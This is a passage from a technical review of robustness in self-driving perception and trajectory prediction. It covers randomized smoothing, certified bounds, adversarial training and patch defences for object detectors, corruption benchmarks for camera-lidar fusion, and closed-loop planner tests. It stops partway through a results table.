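where 0.184 metres is the increase in clean error and 3.818 metres is the reduction in attacked error. Smoothing gives the lower average error only if more than about one track in 22 is under a 25-centimetre attack. Against 1-metre attacks, the figure is 3.8%. With control noise, which costs more clean accuracy but protects better, it is 5.5% for the smaller attack. Deliberate attacks are surely much rarer than any of these rates, so on average error alone the unsmoothed model is better.

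However, comparing average errors treats one error of 5 metres as equal to 50 errors of 10 centimetres, even though the large error could lead to a crash and the small ones might have no effect on the car's plan. If harm grew with the square of the error, and every track had the average error for its condition, the break-even rate would fall from 4.6% to about 0.3%. But the extra 18 centimetres affect every ordinary prediction, including those made while the car is passing a cyclist with little room to spare. The break-even rate also assumes that attacks fall on tracks at random, whereas an attacker would wait for a moment when a wrong prediction was dangerous.

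The results suggest that ordinary tracking errors mostly do not make Trajectron++ fail the way attacks do. If they did, the case for smoothing would be stronger, because tracking errors are far more common than attacks. With random position noise of 25 centimetres, the average of 20 predictions is only 0.341 metres from the truth, although the average does not show how far off each prediction is. Tracking errors that persist from one moment to the next could also have a larger effect than this independent noise.

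### When the average is a path nobody would take

Averaging is riskier when a road user has two distinct options. Suppose an oncoming car may turn left across the road or wait. If half the noisy copies produce each prediction, the average path has the car stopping halfway through the turn, in the middle of the junction.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging each option separately. The method sorts the predictions from the noisy copies into clusters, such as "go" and "stay". It discards the most extreme values in each cluster and averages the rest. It then outputs one of these averages at random, with a probability proportional to the size of its cluster.

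One study tested three kinds of smoothing on 200 left turns from L-GAP, using the TrajFlow predictor. The self-driving car went ahead if the smoothed model gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. The study counted a decision to go ahead as risky if the other driver had also gone.

| Smoothing | Risky decisions |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.5% |
| Average without extreme values | 16.5% |
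| Separate average for each option | 2.5% |

Discarding extreme values, which is meant to make an average more reliable, more than doubled the rate of risky decisions. If most noisy copies lead to "stay", the few that lead to "go" count as extreme and are discarded, so the model becomes almost certain that the other driver will wait. The clustered version keeps the less likely option but also makes the car more cautious. Since a car that always waited would make no risky decisions, a full evaluation would also need to measure how often each version waited unnecessarily.

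The same problem arises when a controller's actions are averaged. In one set of 100 simulated drone flights, the drone could pass through either of two gaps between obstacles. It crashed 36 times without smoothing, 41 times with an average that ignored extreme values, and 10 times with separate averages for each gap.

### What a certified bound guarantees

Unlike a failed attack, a certified bound covers every possible perturbation up to a given size. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, define the goal as a radius R such that

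|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ τ whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ R

where τ is the largest acceptable change in the output and ‖δ‖ is the root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. The guarantee is about stability and not accuracy, since the prediction g(x) may be wrong to begin with.

Such bounds exist because two overlapping clouds of noisy inputs must produce similar averages. If the true input moves by much less than σ, most of the noisy copies could have come from either position. Zhang and Frank show that if the outputs for the noisy copies have variance C, the average can move by at most

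√C × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

Suppose σ is 0.25 metres and the predictions for the noisy copies have a standard deviation of 1 metre. A perturbation with a total size of 10 centimetres can then move the average by at most 42 centimetres. The bound is tighter if the slope of g is also known. For a slope of 1, meaning that a small change in the input moves the output by at most the same distance, it is 21 centimetres.

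Even this tighter bound can be conservative. Zhang and Frank applied a version of it to a network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. For 82 of 100 images, an attack found a perturbation that changed the estimated angle by more than the permitted 10 degrees. These perturbations were on average 3.4 times the certified radius, but two were smaller than the radius. The formula is exact, but the variance and slope are estimates from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with a certain level of confidence.

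### Bounds on pedestrians' paths

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) calculates bounds for predictors of pedestrians' paths, using the median of the noisy predictions instead of the mean. Half the predictions lie below the median. If the input moves by R, the share below that value stays between Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ), so the new median must lie between the corresponding percentiles of the original predictions. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2 metres, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, which the software can find by sorting 100 predictions for each coordinate.

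With σ = 0.08, the bounds are the 11th and 89th percentiles, and with σ = 0.4 they are the 40th and 60th. More noise usually gives a tighter bound but a less accurate prediction. The researchers also derived bounds for the mean, which were much wider because they depend on the full range of possible outputs. A few extreme predictions can move a mean a long way. If predictions can fall anywhere in a 20-metre range and their mean is in the middle, the bound for R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 is 3.8 metres on either side, however closely the predictions agree.

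The table gives final displacement errors in metres for predictions 4.8 seconds ahead. The guaranteed worst case is the distance from the true end point to the furthest point within the bounds.

| Model | Original | Smoothed | Guaranteed worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

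Smoothing raises the clean error by 1% to 8%. EqMotion is the most accurate model and D-Pool has the best guarantee. Bahari and colleagues take this as evidence that the most accurate model need not be the most robust. But D-Pool's advantage is only 7 centimetres, and it loses more clean accuracy than any other model.

Bahari and colleagues reduced the trade-off between accuracy and tight bounds by adding a denoiser, a small network that cleans each noisy copy before the predictor receives it. At a clean error of 1.2 metres, the denoiser reduced the half-width of the bound (measured along its diagonal) from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. Reducing the half-width further, to 0.57 metres, raised the clean error to 1.4 metres.

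The main weakness of these guarantees is that they cover only small perturbations. The radius of 0.1 metres applies to all nine past positions together, so if every position is wrong by the same amount, each can be off by only 3.3 centimetres. Salehi and colleagues put the error of a car's own sensors at long range at 14 centimetres in each coordinate. Independent errors of that size would have a total size of about 59 centimetres across the nine positions. The half-width grows from 0.99 to 1.21 metres when the perturbation may also affect the tracks of other pedestrians.

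A guarantee also doesn't prove that smoothing has made the model more robust, only that its error under attack has a known limit. The published version, *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), reports in its supplement an attack on the original EqMotion, using perturbations of the same total size on part of the data. The attack raised the model's final error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, which is still below the smoothed model's guaranteed worst case of 1.87 metres. A stronger attack might push the original's error above 1.87 metres, but no attack within the radius should push the smoothed model's error past that limit.

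### Guarantees about the true path

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify that predictions stay close to the path the pedestrian really took. They first choose a safety threshold, such as an average error of 2 metres. If a share p of the noisy copies gives predictions within the threshold, and p is more than half, then a majority will still do so after any perturbation up to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

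where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, if p is 99% and σ is 0.4 metres, R is 0.93 metres.

TrajRS offers two versions of this guarantee. The weaker one requires only the best of 20 predicted paths to be within the threshold, so the other 19 could still mislead a planner. The stronger one covers all predicted paths, which in practice means at least 99% of them for each noisy copy. In one scene from the ETH and UCY pedestrian data, with σ = 0.3 metres, the stronger version gave these radii in metres.

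| Model | Threshold 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

A radius of 0.73 metres is about the largest that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at this noise level, even if every copy passes. It allows an error of about 26 centimetres in each of a pedestrian's eight past positions, far more than the 3.3 centimetres above. But the 2-metre threshold is loose, because it is five times the average error of two-point extrapolation on the same collection of recordings, and 2 metres can separate a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the road. AgentFormer and MemoNet receive no guarantee at this threshold, partly because models that predict a wide range of paths usually predict some that are far from the truth.

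TrajRS needs more noise or many more samples to certify a larger radius. The next table shows how noise affects the clean error, measured as the ADE, in metres, of the best of 20 paths.

| Model | No smoothing | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| MID | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
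| MemoNet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

MemoNet's error nearly triples, while Trajectron++ and MID seem to become more accurate. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute such gains to how TrajRS selects its 20 paths. It pools the predictions from all the noisy copies, sorts them into 20 clusters and keeps the most central path of each. These paths probably cover the possibilities better than 20 random ones, which lowers the best-of-20 error. A fairer test would select paths from the unsmoothed model in the same way, and might show that these two models also lose some accuracy when smoothed.

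The two methods also differ in whether a car could use them while driving. Because a desktop graphics card can process the 100 copies in parallel, Bahari and colleagues' smoothed EqMotion takes 0.10 seconds per prediction on one, compared with 0.07 seconds for the original. Its bounds surround the model's own prediction, so the software can calculate them on the road. The stronger TrajRS guarantee requires 1,000 predictions for each of 1,000 noisy copies, or a million paths per scene. It also requires the true future path, so it can only test a predictor on recorded data.

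## Do perception models show the same trade-off?

Training perception models to resist attacks usually reduces their clean accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Making them robust to corruptions such as fog, noise and failed sensors reduces clean accuracy much less, and some designs improve both clean accuracy and robustness to corruptions.

### Why a detector's two tasks complicate adversarial training

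An object detector has to locate each object and identify its class. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) was one of the first attempts to train detectors against attacks. Zhang and Wang studied one-stage detectors, in which a shared network extracts features from the image. From those features, one branch classifies objects and another places boxes around them. Ordinary training minimises the sum of a classification loss and a localisation loss.

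The classification and localisation branches share a network, so an attack on either task damages both. When Zhang and Wang perturbed images to raise only the classification loss, the boxes also became less accurate, and attacks on the localisation loss also led to wrong classes. The last step of detection links the tasks again because it removes duplicate boxes by comparing their positions and class scores, so a well-placed box can be removed if its score is wrong.

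The two losses nevertheless respond differently to changes in the image. Suppose an image has three pixels, and brightening each by one unit changes the classification loss by +3, −1 and +1 and the localisation loss by −1, +3 and +1. An attacker who wants the highest total loss brightens all three pixels, which raises each loss by 3. An attacker who cares only about classification brightens the outer two pixels and darkens the middle one, which raises the classification loss by 5 but lowers the localisation loss by 3. Training a detector only on attacks against the total loss would never expose it to the worst case for either task.

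Zhang and Wang's method, which later papers call MTD, therefore makes two copies of each training image. It perturbs one to raise the classification loss and the other to raise the localisation loss, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. The detector then trains on whichever copy has the higher total loss.

Two papers changed which perturbations the detector trains on. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) balances the loss between classes so that the attack affects every object. Without this balancing, most of the loss in an image with nine cars and one cyclist comes from the cars, so an attack on the total loss may barely affect the cyclist. The paper also addresses the risk that either task's loss grows large enough to dominate training. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) uses attacked images as extra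 training data and normalises their features separately from those of clean images, so that neither group's statistics distort the other's features. In that method, attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking classification alone, which supports Zhang and Wang's decision to treat the tasks separately.

### Early defences and clean accuracy

Early adversarial training made detectors much less accurate on clean images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) compared methods on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. A standard one-stage detector called SSD scored 77.5 mAP on clean images and 1.8 under attack. Adversarial training with a method called MTD made SSD more robust but lowered its clean score to 48.0, a loss of almost 30 points. Yang and colleagues' image classifier lost far less, 10 points of accuracy, though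 accuracy and mAP measure different things.

To find the cause, Dong and colleagues trained an MTD detector for a few more steps on a batch of clean images and then measured its loss on a batch of attacked ones. The loss rose for most images. It rose more when they trained on attacked images and tested on clean ones. Training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images, as expected.

Dong and colleagues also compared the directions in which clean and attacked images would change the detector's parameters. For directions g₁ and g₂, their measure is g₁·g₂/|g₂|², which is zero when the directions are perpendicular. The values were high in most layers and sometimes negative in the first few. Only negative values indicate a conflict, because a positive value means that a small step that helps with one kind of image also helps with the other. Dong and colleagues count every value far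 from zero as interference, including positive ones, so their loss experiment is better evidence of a conflict.

Dong and colleagues' own detector, RobustDet, has several sets of filters. A small network estimates how strongly an attacker has altered the image and weights the sets accordingly, so clean and attacked images pass through different mixtures of filters. The features must also contain enough information to reconstruct the clean image. They report that RobustDet is about as accurate as standard SSD on clean images and more robust than MTD, so most of MTD's lost accuracy was avoidable. But the method depends on recognising attacks, and the detector will use the wrong mixture if an attacker can make a perturbed image look clean to the small network.

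### Are accurate detectors easier to attack?

A strong attack removes almost all of an undefended detector's accuracy. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tests six detectors on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. The attack takes 40 steps and can change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives each detector's mean average precision (mAP) on clean images, on images altered to mislead that detector, and on images altered to mislead the Faster R-CNN in the first row.

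| Detector and image network | Clean | Attack on this detector | Attack on the first detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 0.17 | 7.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 31.8 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 0.02 | 7.7 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 0.04 | 12.8 |

The detectors rank in nearly the same order on clean images and under attack, and the most accurate one on clean images also keeps the most accuracy under attack. This contradicts the idea that more accurate models are more fragile, but it has little practical value, since a detector with an mAP of 1.5 is useless. The last column shows that an attack carries over mainly to detectors with a similar image network. RetinaNet with ResNet-50 does almost as badly as the detector the attack was made for, while Faster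 R-CNN with the Swin network keeps more than half its score.

Chen and colleagues use this difference to detect attacks without retraining anything. They run a second model, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes, and count how many objects both models find in the same place and with the same class. If the detector reports ten objects, the second model reports eight and seven match, the matches make up 70% of the first set and 87.5% of the second, and the score is the harmonic mean of these shares, 0.78. A low score suggests an attack. The score separated clean from attacked images fairly well for all 30 pairs of models, and very well for most. The detector's clean mAP stays the same because its parameters do not change, but the car has to deal with false alarms. The attacks targeted one model at a time, so Chen and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who tries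 to mislead both models in the same way.

### AdROD

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer defence that loses little clean accuracy and protects against attacks that were not in its training. In these attacks, someone attaches a printed pattern to a stop sign, car or person, or places one near a traffic light, to make a detector miss the object. The defence uses a second network to generate ten variants of the detector for every camera frame, so an attacker cannot know in advance which variants the car will use.

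The second network's input is random noise, not the camera image. For each layer of the original detector with weights Θ, it outputs two small matrices, A and B, and the new weights are

Θ′ = Θ + BA

A network that generates only these small corrections needs about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for one that generates all the weights of the same detector, a small version of the widely used YOLO. The same noise also determines how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image, and each variant learns to process images with its own shuffle. Training uses only clean images and penalises variants whose weights are too similar.

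AdROD's clean accuracy depends heavily on how it combines the ten outputs. If it keeps every object that any variant reports, the attack success rate on stop signs falls from 72.8% to 19.5%, but mAP on clean images falls from 56.2 to 42.4 because false detections accumulate. (The attack succeeds in a frame if the detector misses the object, misclassifies it or places its box badly.) Wu and colleagues noticed that a pattern on a real object usually fools some variants and not others, whereas the variants tend to agree about false detections. AdROD therefore keeps confident detections and, among the doubtful ones, only the ten on which the variants disagree most. It then adds the original detector's results on the unshuffled image. With this rule, clean mAP is 54.1 and the success rate is still 19.5%, so almost 12 of the 14 points lost under the first rule were unnecessary for robustness.

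Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with a detector trained on images of stop signs with adversarial patterns. The next table gives success rates averaged over four attacks on stop signs and two on each of the other kinds of object.

| | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 66% | 16% | 19% |
| People | 64% | 66% | 13% |
| Traffic lights | 59% | 36% | 15% |
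| Cars | 89% | 56% | 27% |
| Clean mAP | 56.2 | 53.9 | 54.1 |

Adversarial training protects stop signs slightly better than AdROD but doesn't protect people. Its protection depends on which objects carried the patterns in training, and a developer can't train on every object and pattern. Protection carried over better between Jiao and colleagues' attacks on trajectory predictors, which all altered the same kind of track.

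This adversarial training lowered clean mAP by only 2.3 points, compared with almost 30 for MTD. One likely reason is that a pattern covers part of one object, while MTD's perturbations alter every pixel. The detectors and datasets also differ, so these figures do not isolate the effect of each factor.

AdROD needs much more computation than adversarial training, which adds none once the car is driving. Running all ten variants takes 13 times as long as running the original detector and gives 5.4 frames per second on a computer designed for vehicles. A second version runs only the original detector until an object that the car was tracking suddenly disappears for three frames. This version runs at 68.7 frames per second in normal driving and an average of 13.9 under attack.

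The protection is also weaker in some conditions. In another organisation's vehicle-security challenge, which used a wide-angle camera on a moving vehicle, one attack pattern succeeded in 76% of frames without a defence and in 31% with AdROD. In the synthetic tests, an attacker who knows everything except the random noise can raise the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. The loss of clean accuracy can also be larger. When Wu and colleagues applied AdROD to a Faster R-CNN, clean mAP fell from 25.2 to about 22.2, a loss of 12% instead of 4%.

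### Benchmarks for corruptions

Adversarial robustness and robustness to ordinary changes are different properties, even in the same detector. *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) found that adversarial training helped detectors in surroundings very different from their training data but made them worse in similar surroundings, because the features it discards were still useful there. The training attack that protected better against adversarial examples helped less in new surroundings, so robustness to corruptions needs to be tested separately.

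Most tests for 3D detectors add simulated faults to existing driving datasets. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C use 27 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity:

- four kinds of weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight;
- ten sensor faults, such as missing lidar points, random noise and a narrower field of view;
- three effects of motion, including blur;
- eight changes to individual objects, such as rotation or missing points;
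- two kinds of misalignment between camera and lidar, in space and in time.

*RoboFusion* (2024), a detector that uses both sensors, follows the benchmark's rule that only the validation data contain these faults.

Other benchmarks cover fewer faults or fewer sensors. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates eight lidar faults at three levels of severity and tests 34 models. Two of its datasets are also called KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so scores under those names are not always comparable. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies ten faults to nuScenes and tests five detectors that combine cameras and lidar. When fog or snow affects both sensors, it uses the same visibility for the images and the lidar points.

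### Does the order of detectors change?

Cameras, lidar and combinations of the two are hard to compare fairly, because an average over all corruptions includes different faults for each. For example, Song and colleagues warn in their 2024 review that the benchmark does not test lidar detectors on camera noise. Weather affects both sensors, so it allows a fairer comparison. The next table uses nuScenes-C results from *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents RoboDistill, a detector with camera-only, lidar-only and combined versions. The scores are mAP, and the weather score averages the results for snow, rain, fog and sunlight.

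| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Weather | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 26.3 | 0.63 |
| RoboDistill, cameras only | Cameras | 53.3 | 51.3 | 0.96 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 52.5 | 0.89 |
| RoboDistill, lidar only | Lidar | 65.1 | 64.5 | 0.99 |
| RoboFusion | Both | 69.9 | 67.2 | 0.96 |
| RoboDistill | Both | 70.5 | 68.6 | 0.97 |

The detectors rank in the same order in bad weather as on clean data. The order changes in fog alone, where CenterPoint's score falls to 43.8, below the 51.1 of camera-only RoboDistill. By ratio, lidar-only RoboDistill comes first, although both combined detectors score higher in every kind of weather. Part of RoboDistill's advantage comes from training on the benchmark's own corruptions.

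MultiCorrupt tests only detectors that use both lidar and cameras, so they don't differ in sensor type. Its main score, NDS, combines mAP with how accurately a detector estimates properties such as an object's size and orientation. In the next table, the corrupted score is the clean score multiplied by the average share of it that each detector keeps under corruption. The last two columns give the shares kept with fewer lidar beams and with missing camera frames.

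| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept | Fewer beams | Missing cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 61.0 | 83% | 69% | 95% |
| CMT | 72.9 | 63.1 | 87% | 79% | 97% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 59.3 | 83% | 68% | 97% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 58.4 | 82% | 63% | 99% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 54.9 | 80% | 66% | 84% |

Of the top two detectors, SparseFusion leads CMT by a quarter of a point on clean data but trails it by two points on corrupted data, so CMT has the higher average if more than about 11% of the data are corrupted. The other detectors rank in the same order on clean scores, corrupted scores and ratios. On this evidence, more accurate combined detectors are generally more robust.

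Results for lidar alone are more mixed. Kong and colleagues found that more accurate models usually made fewer errors under corruption but did not keep a larger share of their clean score, and sometimes kept a smaller one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, tested eight lidar detectors on 25 corruptions of KITTI and found an average accuracy drop of 11%. Two-stage detectors, which refine their boxes in a second stage, usually locate objects more accurately than one-stage detectors, but they lost more accuracy under most corruptions. The size of these losses does not show which type scored higher on corrupted data.

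Kong and colleagues also found real reversals among models that label every lidar point with a class such as road, car or building. One of these models, 2DPASS, does well on clean data, but its error on corrupted SemanticKITTI data, averaged over the eight faults, is 6% higher than an older baseline's. Nearly all the difference comes from crosstalk, in which pulses from other vehicles' lidars create false points. 2DPASS makes 72% more errors than the baseline under crosstalk, but 3% fewer on average over the other seven faults. On nuScenes data, its average error is about 1% lower than the baseline's, and its worst fault is motion blur, not crosstalk. These results look more like weakness to particular faults than a general fragility that comes with accuracy.

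### What combining sensors gains and loses

Cameras show colour and texture but measure distance poorly. Lidar supplies accurate distances, though only at sparse points and without colour. In the weather table, RoboDistill scores 53.3 with cameras, 65.1 with lidar and 70.5 with both. The combination also scores highest in bad weather, partly because the sensors fail in different ways. Fog, for instance, blurs a camera's image, while its main effect on lidar is to weaken returns from distant objects.

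The benefit of combining cameras and lidar can disappear when one sensor fails and the detector still relies on it. With a narrower lidar field of view, RoboDistill's combined version falls to 47.3, the same score as its lidar-only version. The camera-only version, which the fault does not affect, still scores 53.3, so the combined detector would do better if it ignored the lidar. A similar problem occurs when one sensor's data are slightly out of date. A moving car then appears in two places, and the combined version falls to 59.9, below the lidar-only version's 65.1 on clean data.

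Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, tested combined detectors under more severe failures. All were trained on clean nuScenes data. The table gives mAP for six of them with one working lidar beam instead of 32, lidar coverage of 90 degrees instead of 360, one of the six cameras missing, or heavy snow in the camera images.

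| Detector | Clean | One beam | 90° view | Five cameras | Snow on cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVTR | 65.4 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| FUTR3D | 67.4 | 11.9 | 19.2 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| MetaBEV | 68.6 | 11.3 | 17.8 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Ding and colleagues' detector | 69.5 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 65.3 | 64.1 |

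TransFusion and FUTR3D are almost equally accurate on clean data, but they depend on different sensors. FUTR3D scores more than twice as high as TransFusion with one lidar beam, but almost 20 points lower with snow on the cameras. Beemelmanns and colleagues explain that TransFusion uses lidar alone to find candidate object locations, which is consistent with its results in both benchmarks. An engineer choosing between these detectors trades robustness to one sensor's failure for robustness to the other's.

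With only one lidar beam, all six detectors score far below BEVFormer, which reaches 41.7 with cameras alone. A car could benefit from a separate camera detector that takes over when the lidar fails, provided the software can recognise the failure.

Some design choices seem to make models more robust. SparseFusion runs separate camera and lidar detectors and exchanges only a little information between them before making a final decision. CMT was trained with one sensor's data missing at random, so it learned to work when either sensor is missing. By contrast, DeepInteraction mixes the two kinds of data early and gives them equal importance, which lets faults in one sensor corrupt the features of the other. Beemelmanns and colleagues suspect that training with missing data explains some of CMT's robustness, but they have not tested whether it would help other designs. If this training lowers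 clean accuracy, the effect must be small, since CMT is within 0.3 points of the top clean score.

### Two designs from 2026

RoboDistill and the detector by Ding and colleagues improve scores on both clean and corrupted data, but by different means. RoboDistill starts from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a visual foundation model that learned to outline objects from more than 11 million images. The idea is that such varied images teach the model to recognise objects and their edges even when rain or fog obscures them.

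Song and colleagues first adapt SAM to driving. They add a simulated fault to an image, hide 75% of the image and train SAM to reconstruct the clean original. Another part of RoboDistill adds lidar depth measurements to the image features, separates coarse structure from fine detail and suppresses detail that looks like noise.

The image model then teaches the lidar part of the detector. During training, the lidar part has to match both the correct class of each object and the probabilities that the image model gives. The weight of the image model's advice is

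w = max(0, 1 − H/log C)

where C is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the image model's probabilities, a measure of how undecided they are. If the image model is certain, w is 1. If it finds all the classes equally likely, w is 0, so a poor image does not mislead the lidar part.

RoboDistill scores 70.5 on clean nuScenes data, compared with 69.9 for its predecessor, RoboFusion. Their average scores over 26 corruptions are 66.2 and 63.3, respectively. These averages exclude faulty motion compensation, for which the published table gives identical figures for nuScenes and KITTI. Nearly two fifths of the gain on corrupted data comes from the two kinds of misalignment.

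The corrupted scores probably overstate how well RoboDistill would handle unfamiliar faults, because its image training simulates the same types of fault as the test. Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on the test's fault types when using their benchmark. On KITTI images with rain, the adapted SAM raises the score for detecting cars from 56.8 to 86.8. When lidar points are missing, a fault that image training cannot prepare for directly, the score rises only from 84.6 to 85.3. RoboDistill is also slow. The largest version processes 3 frames per second on a powerful data-centre processor, while a smaller version reaches 5.8 and loses only 0.4 points of clean mAP.

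Ding and colleagues trained their detector only on clean data, so its results are better evidence of how a detector handles unfamiliar faults. The detector builds on BEVFusion and separates what both sensors measure, such as an object's position and size, from what only one can measure, such as colour or precise depth. The shared information is useful because a fault in one sensor rarely destroys it in the other.

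The training loss separates the features that the sensors share from those specific to each sensor. The camera and lidar data pass through the same small network, and one penalty makes its two outputs similar. Another penalty discourages overlap between this shared output and the sensor-specific features. Both penalties could fall to zero if the network output only zeros, so Ding and colleagues also require that objects be detectable from the shared features alone. Without that requirement, the detector performed worse than BEVFusion on both clean and corrupted data.

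The detector then builds three sets of features, one mainly from the camera, one mainly from the lidar and one from both. A small network weights each set according to the input. Clean mAP rises from BEVFusion's 68.5 to 69.5. Averaged over all the corruptions in the study, mAP rises from 53.0 to 56.8, or from 77.4% to 81.7% of each detector's clean mAP. With heavy fog on both sensors, the score rises from 58.9 to 63.9.

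The design only partly solves the problem of a failed sensor. With one lidar beam, the new detector scores 22.8, twice BEVFusion's score but far below what cameras can achieve alone. Training did not include such failures, and the weighting network evidently shifts too little weight to the cameras.

### How much clean accuracy does robustness to corruptions cost?

These two designs change the detector's structure, so their gains do not show how much robust training alone reduces accuracy. Kong and colleagues isolate that effect better by training one model in several ways. The model labels lidar points from SemanticKITTI, and its score, like mAP, runs from 0 to 100.

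Their method has two parts. The model divides space into small boxes called voxels, and the first part varies their size slightly at random during training so that the model does not depend on exact boundaries. The second part gives one copy of the model all the lidar points and another copy a random 40% to 60% of them, and penalises differences between their outputs. The method does not simulate any of the benchmark's eight faults. Kong and colleagues tried it with standard changes to the training data, such as rotating a scene, and with a stronger technique that mixes parts of different scenes.

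| Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.8 | 51.4 |
| Standard, with robust training | 62.7 | 53.7 |
| Mixed scenes | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Mixed scenes, with robust training | 68.1 | 61.1 |

Mixing scenes raises both scores by 6 to 7 points, a much larger effect than robust training has. Robust training causes almost no loss on clean data for the standard model. For the better model, it lowers the score by 1.1 points on clean data and raises it by 2.5 on corrupted data, so the average score falls unless more than about 31% of the data are corrupted. This loss may appear only once a model makes good use of its training data, as with a well-tuned Kalman filter.

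Making perception models more robust can reduce their clean accuracy with both kinds of perturbation, but the loss is much clearer with adversarial ones. The defences with published before-and-after scores reduced clean mAP by between 2 and 30 points, although RobustDet's results suggest that the larger losses are avoidable. For corruptions, the one direct test found a loss of about a point at most, and gains from better data or a better way of combining sensors can outweigh it. The difference may arise partly because an attacker can push thousands of pixels in the most harmful direction at once, which forces the detector to give up features that are useful on clean images. Fog or a missing camera leaves much of the information intact, and a detector that learns to use it need not lose accuracy on clean inputs.

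## Does lower average error make the car drive more safely?

Lower average error does not reliably make a car drive more safely. In the most detailed closed-loop comparison of learned predictors, switching planners reduced collisions far more than switching between good predictors. One reason is that displacement error measures how many metres a prediction is off, regardless of how the mistake affects the car's plan.

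### One metre in two directions

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 m/s, 80 metres behind another car moving at the same speed. If the predictor places the other car 1 metre too far along the lane, the predicted gap is 3.24 seconds instead of 3.20, a difference too small to change what a well-designed planner does.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in the middle of the next lane, which is 3.5 metres wide. Its side is 85 centimetres from the lane line. If it moves 1 metre towards the self-driving car's lane, it will be 15 centimetres over the line. A predictor that misses this movement also makes a 1-metre error, but this time the planner gets no warning of a cut-in. A predictor that wrongly predicts a cut-in has the same error and makes the car brake unnecessarily.

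### Eight predictors and two planners

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected predictors to planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The study used three learned predictors (MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot) and a smaller version of each, with 50% to 86% fewer parameters. It also used a kinematic predictor, which extended each road user's current motion and ignored the map, and a "perfect" predictor, which replayed what the other road users actually did.

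Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the researchers picked 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the car and another road user were due at the same point within 3 seconds of each other. The scenes include merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings. None of the learned predictors had been trained on nuPlan data.

Both planners are designed to make progress along a route without jerky steering or acceleration. The single-path planner, MPCC, uses only the most probable path for each road user and relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. The contingency planner, RBMPCC, prepares several plans, each avoiding one or more of the predicted paths.

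nuPlan scores each drive from 0 to 1 for progress, comfort and distance from danger, and gives 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. In the table, minADE6 comes from ordinary test data, and "inconsistency" measures how much predictions change from one moment to the next. The last two columns give the average score and the number of collisions in 50 drives.

| Predictor | minADE6 (m) | Inconsistency | Single-path planner | Contingency planner |
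|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.746, 6 collisions | 0.881, 1 collision |
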